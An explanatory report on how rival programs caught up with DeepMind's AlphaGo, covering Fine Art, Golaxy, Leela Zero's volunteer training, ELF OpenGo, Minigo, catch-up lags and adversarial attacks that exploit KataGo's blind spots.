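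Two stones is still a serious test for the strongest programs. In July 2026, KataGo, a freely downloadable program, gave two stones to the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, and won the first game of a three-game match. It ran on four consumer graphics cards and had 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Fine Art was already winning at a similar handicap in January 2018, though in quick online games.

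### DeepZenGo

DeepZenGo had a much longer history. The Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima had been developing its predecessor, Zen, since at least 2009. On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended, Zen still needed three handicap stones to beat the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi. By the following spring it had a high win rate against professionals in even games.

The main programs had added neural networks in between. Liu told Synced that DeepZenGo and Crazy Stone had both done so in the past year, and that DeepZenGo had improved the most. Liu was a rival, but this account fits the dates. DeepZenGo probably took less from DeepMind than Fine Art did, since Zen already had a well-developed tree search and mainly lacked the two networks.

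In autumn 2017 DeepZenGo won 100 games in a row against professionals. In the forum thread *Pros making progress against AI*, one reader asked whether it had overtaken Master, whose streak had ended at 60. Uberdude thought not, because DeepZenGo's opponents were mostly young or elderly Japanese professionals, considerably weaker than the players Master had beaten. The first reader also noticed that DeepZenGo was rated above 3,800 on a server for Go programs, and Ke Jie 3,666 on a list of human players. But the two scales have different starting points. The server fixes the old program GNU Go at 1,800, while DeepMind's paper, which used the human scale, rated a version of it at 431.

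Pookpooi considered DeepZenGo and Fine Art the two leading programs still playing in public. They met again on 10 December 2017 in the final of another computer tournament, the AI Ryusei, and Fine Art won.

### Golaxy

Golaxy appeared six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. A Beijing company developed it with funding from the investment firm NCF Group. On 27 April 2018 it beat Ke Jie, by then ranked second in the world, in an even game in Fuzhou. Ke said afterwards that he had not been far behind at first but had felt "bitterly powerless" in the middle of the game, according to China Daily's *Ke Jie defeated by domestic AI Go program* (2018).

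Before that match, Golaxy had won 28 of 30 games against leading professionals, including Park Junghwan, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018). The developer's *Golaxy Brief Introduction* adds that the program played White in those games without komi, the points White usually receives to compensate for moving second. It also claims 40 wins in 41 games after the match with Ke. In August 2018 Golaxy won an international tournament for Go programs in Nanning, China, a month after finishing second to Fine Art in the Tencent competition.

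Jin Xing, chairman of the company behind Golaxy, said that the program had learnt from the AlphaGo paper but had gone beyond it in its input features, network structure and algorithm, as Gao reported in *Chinese AI Go program wins faceoff with top player Ke Jie*. Zhao Xing, a member of the research team, told reporters that the algorithm was very different from AlphaGo's. The most specific difference the developers gave was that Golaxy tried to increase its winning margin as well as its chance of winning, so it did not play safe once it was ahead. Jin also said that Golaxy could reach AlphaGo's level from fewer games, but gave no figures.

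It is unclear how long Golaxy took to build. The company dates Golaxy's early development to April 2018, but the program launched on 12 April and was beating top professionals within days. Work must have started earlier, possibly before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out.

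## How was AlphaGo Zero rebuilt outside DeepMind?

Several groups rebuilt AlphaGo Zero in public from the October 2017 paper and gave away the results, while Tencent and the company behind Golaxy said little about how their strongest programs worked. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released the code of Leela Zero a week after the paper appeared and trained it on volunteers' home computers. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on up to 2,000 GPUs and released it on 2 May 2018, after it won all 20 of its games against four of the world's best players. Engineers at Tencent's WeChat built PhoenixGo, and a group of Go enthusiasts with access to Google's hardware built Minigo.

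### Leela Zero's volunteers

Pascutto had already written a strong chess program, Sjeng, and a Go program, Leela, which learned from human games and contained hand-written Go knowledge. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), he put his own Go strength at about 15 to 20 kyu and said he had last played almost 20 years earlier.

On 20 October 2017, two days after DeepMind's paper went online, Pascutto told a mailing list for Go programmers that he had rebuilt the full 40-block network. His message, *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017), reported that he needed about 9.3 seconds to choose one self-play move with a fast consumer graphics card, compared with DeepMind's 0.4 seconds. At that speed, a single card would take about 1,700 years to repeat the 40-day run. A home computer could run a finished network well enough to play strongly, but Go players lacked the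 weights, so Pascutto proposed that volunteers produce them together. He expected about 10 people to join, or 80 with a lot of luck.

The work was easy to share because self-play games don't depend on one another. Hundreds of computers can play them without communicating, and if one drops out, the project loses only an unfinished game. Training the network on the games takes far less computing than playing them. Pascutto estimated that his card could do 1,000 training steps in about four and a half hours, but would need eight and a half days to play the 400 games DeepMind used to test each new network.

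Leela Zero therefore left the training in one place and spread the games among the volunteers. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, describe the same arrangement in Leela Chess Zero, a sister project for chess. The cycle had four steps:

1. A volunteer installs a small program, the client, which contacts the project's server and fetches the current best network.
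2. The client plays a game against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move, and uploads the positions with their search probabilities and the result.
3. The project trains a new network on the games it has collected.
4. Clients also play the test games that decide whether the new network replaces the current best.

This is AlphaGo Zero's cycle, including the test that AlphaZero had dropped. The network's design was almost the same too. The Leela Zero project page lists one deliberate change, which corrected a small flaw in DeepMind's inputs. Networks of this kind treat the area outside the board as zeros. DeepMind used a single grid to show whose turn it was, filled with ones for Black and zeros for White, so the edge of the board showed up as a step from one to zero only when Black was to play. Leela Zero used two grids, one for each colour, so one of them always marked the edge.

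The volunteers started on 10 November 2017. Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported that by the following April, about 500 people were connecting every day, and the number connected at once had never fallen below 200. The response surprised Pascutto, who had based his guess of 10 on Stockfish, a chess program whose developers also rely on volunteers' computers. He told Xinhua that the project was still probably several hundred times slower than DeepMind, which had used about 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero.

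### Starting with a small network

Leela Zero's first network had one residual block with 8 filters. A filter is the part of a layer that detects one kind of pattern, so a network with more filters can detect more patterns in each layer. By January 2018 the project was using 5 blocks with 64 filters. DeepMind's networks had 20 or 40 blocks with 256 filters.

A small network takes much less computation to run. David Wu, who later developed KataGo, estimated the computation as proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of filters (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). By that rule, evaluating a position with Leela Zero's January network took 1/64 as much computation as with DeepMind's 20-block network and 1/128 as much as with the 40-block one. The volunteers could therefore play many more games, and everyone could see sooner whether the system worked at all.

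Álvaro Begué, replying on the mailing list, had advised Pascutto to scale the problem down until he had some experience. Pascutto agreed, and pointed out that if the project kept all the game records, it could use them to train a larger network whenever the smaller one stopped improving.

Early mistakes would also do less harm. A volunteer called Aram wrote in the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) that one bug had made progress extremely slow over the first 800,000 games. Wu estimated that the first 10–15% of the run was affected. The 800,000 games were about 4% of the 20 million that the project had played by 2020, so Wu probably included other bugs or measured the run differently.

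The thread began because Leela Zero had not produced a better network since New Year. Aram thought a gap of one to three days was too short to worry about. DeepMind's program had also stalled at times, but it had so much more hardware that the stalls passed quickly and barely showed on its graphs. A new network appeared the same day, about 200 Elo points stronger in games against its predecessor. By then an older version had played more than 200 games against humans on Fox Go and reached 4 dan.

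Forum members also asked whether such a small network could handle ladders. Each layer passes information only one point further, and the network had 11 layers, while a ladder between opposite corners can run 12 points diagonally. Pascutto replied that information from both ends could meet in the middle, and that the final layers connected the whole board anyway. Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector, had trained networks to mark stones that could not escape capture, and they learned to solve ladders up to nearly the distance that their layers could cover. A network could therefore learn ladders if it was trained on them directly, but self-play didn't do that. On 9 January another member posted a game in which Leela Zero misplayed a ladder against a human.

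The project enlarged its network step by step, using games from the earlier networks. Aram had expected it to fix its bugs on the small network and then start again with a larger one. The best network of 25 April 2018 had 15 blocks with 192 filters and needed about 27 times as much computation to run as January's network. Later networks had 40 blocks with 256 filters, the same size as DeepMind's largest.

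### Leela Zero against professionals and other programs

In early April 2018, five months after the volunteers started, Leela Zero beat several Chinese professionals, including national champions, on the online platform Yike Weiqi. The platform's head, Fu Qixuan, told Xinhua that the program was "beginning to feel like AlphaGo". It also made some very amateurish mistakes. Pascutto said that programs trained on human games made them too, but that they stood out more in Leela Zero because nobody had added human knowledge to compensate. Xinhua did not report how many games Leela Zero played or lost, so it is unclear how reliably the program could beat strong professionals.

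On 27 and 28 April, Leela Zero played in a tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou, China. Forum members followed the results round by round in *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt* (Vargo, 2018). Leela Zero beat Dolbaram, a Korean program that had recently beaten DeepZenGo, but lost to Fine Art and twice to PhoenixGo. In one loss to PhoenixGo, a very large group of its stones died. Leela Zero finished third of eight.

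Pascutto's aims had grown with the number of volunteers. He told the European Go Federation that he had first wanted only to find out whether a distributed project could reproduce DeepMind's results. He then hoped to overtake his older program, Leela, and the other public programs, then to beat a professional, and finally to surpass humans altogether. In May 2018 he was sure that Leela Zero had surpassed humans, though the published results were less conclusive. A much stronger program had just become available to the volunteers.

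### Borrowing from Facebook, and the end of the project

Facebook released ELF OpenGo's weights on 2 May 2018. Its networks were interchangeable with Leela Zero's, so Leela Zero's software could run a Facebook network without retraining. Leela Zero began adding ELF OpenGo's self-play games to its training data, and Wu thought this probably sped up its learning.

Network 157 was the last before the change, according to *Results*, the Minigo team's log of its own training runs. Only the networks up to that point are evidence of what volunteers could achieve by themselves. The volunteers had brought Leela Zero to professional strength in about half a year, but it was still well behind ELF OpenGo. The later networks still used no human games, because ELF OpenGo had also learned from self-play alone, but part of their strength came from Facebook's hardware.

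Leela Zero eventually caught up with Facebook's program, ELF OpenGo. Wu tested Leela Zero's networks up to number 225 and found the last several much stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network when both used 1,600 simulations per move. This comparison favoured Leela Zero, whose networks by then had twice as many blocks as ELF OpenGo's and took longer to run. The result was closer in an informal match at roughly equal time, which Vargo reported in *LZ's progression*. ELF OpenGo, using twice as many simulations per move, beat network 213 by 19 games to 18.

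The volunteers took about two and a half years to play their first 20 million games, an average of about 22,000 a day. The forum member ez4u recalled in *Leela Zero has less and less people helping to train* (2020) that Pascutto had wanted to stop in 2019 because he had achieved his goals. Others wanted to continue to about 30 million games, roughly the number in DeepMind's 40-day run. By July 2020, fewer than 50 clients were still connected, and together they produced 2,500 to 3,500 games a day. At that rate, the remaining 10 million games would have taken about ten more years.

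Many users had moved to KataGo, which by June 2020 was stronger than Leela Zero's best networks. It also supported handicap games, different komi values and several rule sets, whereas Leela Zero's developers had concentrated on reproducing DeepMind's work. Pascutto's server closed on 15 February 2021. Volunteers were still contributing to KataGo's training in 2026.

Leela Zero mattered to players because it was freely available as well as strong. Pascutto complained to Xinhua that AlphaGo had left Go players with only a few games to study, and he put Leela Zero's networks and data in the public domain. In ez4u's view, this availability, together with the analysis program Lizzie, did more than anything else to bring AI into professional Go, at least in Japan. Professionals could now use a very strong program to analyze any position.

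### ELF OpenGo

Yuandong Tian and a colleague in Facebook's AI research group had built Darkforest, a Go program that had entered the 2017 UEC Cup. The group also had ELF, its own software for training programs to play games. ELF OpenGo used Darkforest's code to apply the rules of Go and an extended version of ELF to manage the training.

The project started after DeepMind had published both the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers. In its announcement of 2 May 2018, Facebook AI Research (2018) said it had begun the work earlier that year, so it took about four months at most. The timeline in Tian's talk *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* shows the program reaching amateur level and then improving quickly, at a point Tian labelled "model takes off". The prototype was ready and the matches against professionals took place in April.

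At first the team copied AlphaGo Zero's system closely. According to Tian, between 300 and 2,000 GPUs played the training games, 100 more tested new networks and 8 trained them. A GPU is most efficient when it evaluates many positions together, so each one played 32 games at once. This produced more games in total but slowed each game to about an hour, while a new network was ready every 10 to 15 minutes. The team therefore switched to AlphaZero's faster method, and the prototype came from a mixture of the two.

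In April 2018 the prototype played five games against each of four South Korean professionals, all among the top 30 in the world:

| Player | World rank at the time | ELF OpenGo's result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Ji-seok | 3 | 5–0 |
| Shin Jin-seo | 5 | 5–0 |
| Park Yeonghun | 23 | 5–0 |
| Choi Cheolhan | 30 | 5–0 |

ELF OpenGo ran on a single V100 GPU. It had 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, and did not calculate during its opponents' turns. The professionals could think for as long as they liked. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest lasted more than six. Tian and colleagues paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning.

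These conditions make the result more convincing than Fine Art's wins in quick online games. If the program's true chance of winning each game had been below 86%, it would have won 20 in a row less than 5% of the time. That suggests it was at least about 300 Elo points stronger than these opponents. In some games the program's estimate of its chances dropped suddenly, often because it had misjudged a ladder, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

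Tian reported that ELF OpenGo also won all 27 of its games against professionals from Taiwan with one-fortieth of the search, about 2,000 simulations per move.

Facebook then tested the prototype against Leela Zero. It announced a score of 198–2 at the release and later published a longer match, which ELF OpenGo won 980–18, implying a lead of about 700 Elo points. Both programs had 50 seconds per move, and Leela Zero used its network of 25 April. ELF OpenGo had the larger network, with 20 blocks and 224 filters compared with 15 and 192, but by Wu's rule each evaluation also took about 1.8 times as much computation. With equal time, size alone is unlikely to explain such a one-sided result. Leela Zero was still improving and had received less training.

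### Facebook's second training run

The prototype's weights were available to download, so anyone could check how well it played. But nobody could repeat the training, because the team had changed the code while it was running and no single version had taken the network from random play to its final form. Tian and colleagues therefore declined to publish further details of the training. The prototype showed that a group outside DeepMind could build a program this strong, but it left open whether DeepMind's published method was enough, because some unrecorded change might have made the difference.

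Facebook then trained a second network from random weights, using settings that it published. Tian labelled this stage "Reproduce our own progress!" on his timeline. The new network had 20 blocks and 256 filters, the same size as the network in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The team used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and 8 for training. It followed AlphaZero's method closely but had to choose several settings that DeepMind had not specified.

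The run lasted about 16 days and produced about 20 million games. It had three stages of 500,000 training steps each, and the size of each adjustment to the weights was cut to a tenth at the start of the second and third stages. According to Tian and colleagues, the network became superhuman after nine days. They chose the version from 1.29 million steps as their final one because it performed best against the others.

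That network never played a series against top professionals. The team called it superhuman because it was stronger than the prototype, which had beaten them. The version chosen as final was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, but the network at the very end of training won only about 60% of its games against the prototype, a lead of about 70 points. Strength rose and fell between successive networks throughout the run, so the choice of version mattered. Either lead supports the superhuman claim, since the prototype had a large margin over the professionals.

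Tian and colleagues judged the network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block versions, but they could not play it against them. They did not claim to have matched the 40-block AlphaGo Zero.

Early in self-play training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned games it might still have won. The stored games then contained too many White wins, which could have reinforced the mistake. The software sampled equal numbers of Black and White wins for training, and the network recovered.

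Ladders remained a weakness throughout training. On a set of 100 difficult ladder positions, the network's play improved, got worse each time the team reduced the size of the adjustments, and then improved again. Late in training it still made mistakes, even with four times the usual number of simulations. Tian thought the program stayed strong because it had learned to avoid such positions.

In 2019 Facebook AI Research released the second network, along with all 20 million games and 1,500 networks saved during training. The code was also public. Another group with enough hardware could therefore repeat the training run and compare its progress with Facebook's at each stage, which nobody could do with AlphaGo Zero or Facebook's own prototype.

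### PhoenixGo and Minigo

PhoenixGo played in the Fuzhou tournament under the name BensonDarr. It lost to Fine Art in the second round, then beat it in the final to win the event. It also won both of its games against Leela Zero. The tournament shows that a second Tencent team could get close to Fine Art within about six months of the AlphaGo Zero paper. It doesn't prove that PhoenixGo was the stronger of Tencent's two programs, because each side had only 30 minutes of main time and programs of similar strength can easily beat each other in individual games. Tencent then released an open-source version of PhoenixGo, which it never did with Fine Art.

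Minigo took much longer. It grew out of MuGo, a program that Brian Lee had based on the first AlphaGo paper. The developers of Minigo had computing resources from Google, but the project had no connection with DeepMind. They wanted to reproduce the papers faithfully in code that other people could read and learn from, and said explicitly that they were not trying to make the strongest program. They also wrote down what went wrong. The following summary of their main runs comes from *Results*:

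| Run | Dates | Board | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2017 | 9×9 | Reached middling amateur strength on about 1,000 processor cores, despite serious errors in the code |
| Second | December 2017–January 2018 | 19×19 | Beat basic programs but lost consistently to the top ones |
| Third | January–February 2018 | 19×19 | Failed because a bug made the training data almost meaningless |
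| Fourth | February–March 2018 | 9×9 | Reached professional strength in about a week |
| v5 | March–April 2018 | 19×19 | Stalled and did not recover |
| v7 | May–July 2018 | 19×19 | Improved on v5, then stalled after about 530 networks |
| v9 | 19 July–1 August 2018 | 19×19 | Played 14 million games on about 600 TPUs; beat every professional who tried it but not Leela Zero |
| v10 | 28 August–14 September 2018 | 19×19 | Played 22 million games; beat v9 but remained weaker than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo |

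In the first run, part of the network was wrong, but the program still learned to play on a small board, so the developers wrongly assumed that the code was ready for the full board. After that, they could no longer trust small experiments to reveal mistakes. They changed settings during the second run and had trouble telling which changes had helped.

From July 2018, Minigo had enough TPUs to finish a run in two weeks. Its v9 run produced almost three times as many games as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. It still fell short of the best Leela Zero network trained without ELF OpenGo's games, although Minigo had far more powerful machines than Leela Zero's volunteers. A lack of computing power had held the project back, but it was clearly not the only problem.

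The developers then investigated their remaining doubts one at a time. One version began with professional games instead of random play. It started out much stronger but never reached the level of the best self-play versions. During a later run, v14, the developers changed how the search values moves it has not yet tried, a detail they had misunderstood. The program improved sharply and beat Leela Zero's network 157, the last one trained without Facebook's games. It was also the first Minigo version to read ladders consistently. The next run, v15, used the corrected setting from the start and did slightly better.

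The project's paper, *Minigo* (2019), reports that ten days of training on 800 Cloud TPUs, which Google rents to outside customers, produced a program that could play evenly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Whether the programs were evenly matched depends on the opponent's version, since Leela Zero's networks improved a great deal after number 157. Tian and colleagues (2019) placed Minigo, PhoenixGo and the Japanese program AQ at about the level of Leela Zero, but considered ELF OpenGo the strongest open-source program on equal hardware.

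## How long did it take rivals to catch up?

Rivals took between six months and about two years to catch up with DeepMind, depending on which of its achievements they matched. Each lag below is the time from a public DeepMind result to the first rival result of comparable strength.

| What the rival had to match | DeepMind's result | Rival's result | Lag | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
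| Beating top professionals in even games | AlphaGo Lee beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Fine Art starts winning about 90% of online games against champions, February 2017 | 11 months | Moderate: many games, but fast ones |
| AlphaGo Master's strength | Master wins 60 online games, New Year 2017 | Fine Art beats professionals while giving two stones, January 2018 | 12 months | Indirect: the programs never met |
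| Superhuman play without human games | AlphaGo Zero paper, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo beats four top professionals 20–0, April 2018 | 6 months | Strong |
| Strength of the 40-block AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Zero paper, October 2017 | Leela Zero or KataGo, between February 2019 and June 2020 | 16–32 months | Weak: an estimate from ratings and network sizes |

### Beating top professionals

AlphaGo Lee's match gives a clear starting date, but five games are modest evidence of strength. A player only as good as Lee Sedol would win at least four of them about 19% of the time. Grace instead dates top human-level play to 2017, based on AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins in 100 games against Master. If Master could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, AlphaGo Zero should beat him in more than half. A standard that strict would also require better evidence of Fine Art's strength than a few weeks of online games,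 so it would move both the starting date and the date rivals caught up.

Fine Art played far more games than AlphaGo Lee, but most were fast, which favours programs. Discussing Master's online games, one Korean professional quoted by pookpooi estimated that players lose 4–5 points in rapid games compared with standard ones, more than half the value of moving first. Counting to April 2017, when Fine Art had good results with an hour per player, would lengthen the lag to 13 months. Counting to November 2016, when it won five of six games against Park Junghwan, would shorten it to eight.

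The best single date for when a rival caught up is February 2017, when Fine Art suddenly began to beat Ke Jie consistently. Like AlphaGo, Fine Art was a series of versions under one name, so a win rate over several months combines the results of different versions.

### Matching Master

Master won all 60 of its fast online games. About ten and a half months later, a new version of Fine Art won 99 out of 100. A program that wins 99% of its games has a 55% chance of winning 60 in a row, so the two programs may have been equally strong. But one may also have been much stronger than the other, because once a program wins nearly every game against humans, further improvement barely changes its score.

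Handicap games can still separate programs at this level, but DeepMind never had AlphaGo play any against professionals, so the only evidence of how Master would have done is what professionals expected. In the discussion that pookpooi quoted, one player thought professionals would still beat Master with two stones, and another put the chance at 50%. Lee Sedol was also confident that two stones would be enough. If they were right, Fine Art was at least as strong as Master by January 2018, when it won 30 of 34 games at that handicap.

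But they may have underestimated Master. Aja Huang, the DeepMind scientist who placed AlphaGo's stones in its matches, wrote that Master had beaten him in slow games when he started with four handicap stones. According to the International Go Federation, he had never imagined this could happen. Huang is a strong amateur, so his losses do not establish how a professional would have done.

Fine Art's handicap games were also quick, and Ke Jie's two stones were worth only about 15 points because he gave komi. If quick play made him 4–5 points weaker, Fine Art overcame a handicap equivalent to only about 10 points in a slow game.

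The 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo shows how hard a two-stone handicap can be to overcome in slow games. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game but won the second by 4.5 points, and it values his handicap at about 17 points. He opened with long standard sequences that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo also had to stop calculating during his turns. Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

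Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give both sides roughly equal chances. Professionals have learned a great deal from programs since 2018, so KataGo's defeat does not mean it was weaker than the version of Fine Art that beat Ke. But Fine Art's quick wins are weak evidence that it could have given two stones in a long match.

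DeepMind's handicap tests cannot settle the question, because the three-stone gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master came from games between the two programs. Silver explained in an online Q&A in October 2017 that self-play makes AlphaGo especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. Its networks also had no special training for handicap games. Okun reported that professionals in Wuzhen suggested another reason, which is that AlphaGo plays safe when it is ahead. A version that starts with three extra stones may therefore let its opponent catch up, whereas a human might defend the lead better.

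### Superhuman play without human games

ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its slow games against top professionals six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and about four months after the AlphaZero preprint. The wins show that another group could train a superhuman program without human games. They don't show that ELF OpenGo was as strong as AlphaGo Zero, because a program can be 300 Elo points stronger than the best humans and still lose almost every game to a better program.

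Differences in hardware make it harder to compare the two programs. ELF OpenGo used one V100 GPU and 50 seconds per move against the professionals, while AlphaGo Zero's published rating comes from games with four TPUs and five seconds per move. ELF OpenGo gained about 200 points for each doubling of simulations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an early KataGo network gained 834 points from 1,600 to 80,000 simulations, or about 150 per doubling. At these rates, ten times as much computing power during a game adds about 500 to 650 points.

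### The 40-block AlphaGo Zero

No rival ever played the 40-block AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind published some of its games, and later programs can analyze every move in them. But when a program chooses a different move, the analysis alone does not show which move is better.

According to pookpooi's summary of a talk, Hassabis said DeepMind had not found the point at which AlphaGo Zero would stop improving. DeepMind ended the 40-day run because it needed the computers for other work.

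Ratings from separate pools can be compared through a common opponent, but the result depends heavily on the opponent chosen. Wang and colleagues tried this with a copy of AlphaZero trained with DeepMind's original code. The copy had never played KataGo or a human, but it had a rating against two older programs, GNU Go and Pachi. With 800 simulations per move, the comparison through GNU Go put it at 3,174 on a scale where the top human had 3,845. The comparison through Pachi gave 3,419 or 3,813, depending on Pachi's settings. A comparison through earlier AlphaGo versions placed it slightly above Lee Sedol. Depending on the comparison used, the same program could rank around 300th in the world or close to first.

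Ratings can also rise too much within a pool. Tian and colleagues explain that if developers compare each network only with the one before it, a network's rating rises whenever it beats its predecessor, even if it does worse against older networks. Suppose network B beats network A in 75% of games, and network C beats B in 75%. Each result implies a lead of about 191 points, so C's total lead over A is about 382 points, which predicts that C will win 90% of their games. In practice C might win only 85%, which implies a lead of 300 points. Tian and colleagues' own ratings of this kind did not show a fall in strength that appeared when they compared all the networks with one another.

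Wang and colleagues read a rating of about 4,500 for the three-day AlphaGo Zero from a graph in DeepMind's paper, nearly 700 points below the 40-day version and about 360 below Master. Facebook's second ELF OpenGo network was arguably comparable to the three-day version, so it was probably weaker than Master too. When Tian and colleagues published their paper in February 2019, they still considered ELF OpenGo the strongest open-source program on equal hardware, so probably no open-source program matched the 40-day version before then. Fine Art or Golaxy might have done so, but outsiders could not check.

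Later open-source programs probably closed the gap. Leela Zero's 40-block networks of 2019 were much stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network at equal simulations, and KataGo had overtaken those networks by June 2020. An open-source program could plausibly have matched AlphaGo Zero by then, but nobody has measured these programs against it.

The case is better for KataGo's strongest network of 2022. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that this network, with 512 simulations per move, was about 940 points stronger than the best network from KataGo's first paper was with 1,600. That older network was already slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo's final one. Even if the ratings somewhat exaggerate the 940-point difference, it is probably enough to cover the 700-point gap between DeepMind's three-day and 40-day versions. Wang and colleagues also thought the latest KataGo versions were likely stronger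 than AlphaGo Zero, given KataGo's long training and four years of improvements in methods. The lag was therefore probably 16 to 32 months, with a central estimate of two years, and very likely no more than about five years.

### Counting from when a program existed

DeepMind had some form of AlphaGo Zero by April 2017. If we count from then, ELF OpenGo was twelve months behind instead of six. The estimated lag behind the 40-block version also grows by six months if DeepMind had already trained that version by April.

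The gap between the first wins over professionals also depends on the starting date. Fine Art won eight games in a row against the professional Ko Reibun in September 2016. That was 11 months after AlphaGo Fan's private match with Fan Hui and seven months after DeepMind announced the result.

Counting from when a program first existed is a better measure of how far ahead DeepMind was, while counting from publication is a better measure of how quickly others could respond. However, DeepMind sometimes published a result long before the method behind it. Fine Art's two-stone wins came 12 months after Master's online games but only three months after DeepMind described how Master worked. Rivals such as the company behind Golaxy also had strong programs before showing them in public, so comparing DeepMind's private dates with its rivals' public ones exaggerates DeepMind's lead.

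### Why beating professionals does not prove strength against everyone

These comparisons assume that a program that beats a strong player will also beat a weaker one. Wang and colleagues found an exception when they trained programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversaries beat KataGo running at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs.

An adversary learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, but it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and trains only on its own moves. During its search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run that network on any position but cannot read its weights. The adversary starts with random play, so it first faces early, weak versions of KataGo. As it begins to win, the researchers match it against stronger networks and then increase the number of simulations those networks use. The adversary's network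 has only 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network the researchers attacked.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, stones that cannot survive still count until the opponent captures them. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass before capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but only 15% when KataGo used eight simulations per move. A rule against passing too early stopped the trick completely.

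Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

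| KataGo network or defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, with more of this training | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
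| December 2023 network, with more of this training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network, with still more training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attacks | Final attack from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attacks | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attacks | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
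| Vision transformer instead of the usual network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Extra search helps, but not enough to make KataGo safe. It still lost most games when it ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

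KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but it recovered after more training against the new networks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they trained KataGo against a new adversary in each of nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network processes the board through small local patterns, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

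New adversaries beat all three defences, often after training with a small fraction of the defender's computation. Training on known attacks reliably protected against those attacks but not against new variations, even ones that humans found just as easy to answer. However, the nine-round defence made a separately trained adversary much less effective when KataGo searched more. Since the transformer also lost to a ring attack, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions.

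Combining the two kinds of network offers partial protection. *ResTNet* (2024) alternated residual and transformer layers in one network and reported that this significantly reduced the ring attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues noted that the network was still vulnerable.

DeepMind's rivals share the weakness. The original ring adversary, which was not trained against either program, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players have used the same attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art.

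Outsiders cannot test AlphaGo this way because they have no working copy to play against. The closest evidence is Timbers and colleagues' attack on the AlphaZero copy. Their team included two of AlphaZero's developers. Wang and colleagues report that the attacking program won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero learned by the same kind of self-play, so it probably has similar weaknesses that its games against other AlphaGo versions did not reveal.

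## How much did computing cost hold rivals back?

The computing required was a serious obstacle for groups that tried to repeat AlphaGo Zero's training, but a much smaller one for groups that followed the 2016 AlphaGo paper. AlphaGo Zero ran a full search for every move of its training games, so they took over a thousand times as much computing to produce as the games AlphaGo Fan's policy network played without search.

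### 1,700 years on one graphics card

Pascutto based his estimate of 1,700 years for the 40-day run on a short calculation. He timed the 40-block network on a GTX 1080 Ti, one of the best consumer graphics cards of 2017. The card evaluated 16,000 positions in 93 seconds, or about 172 per second. A search of 1,600 simulations needs about 1,600 evaluations, so each move took 9.3 seconds. DeepMind had reported 29 million games, and Pascutto assumed that they lasted 200 moves on average:

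29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

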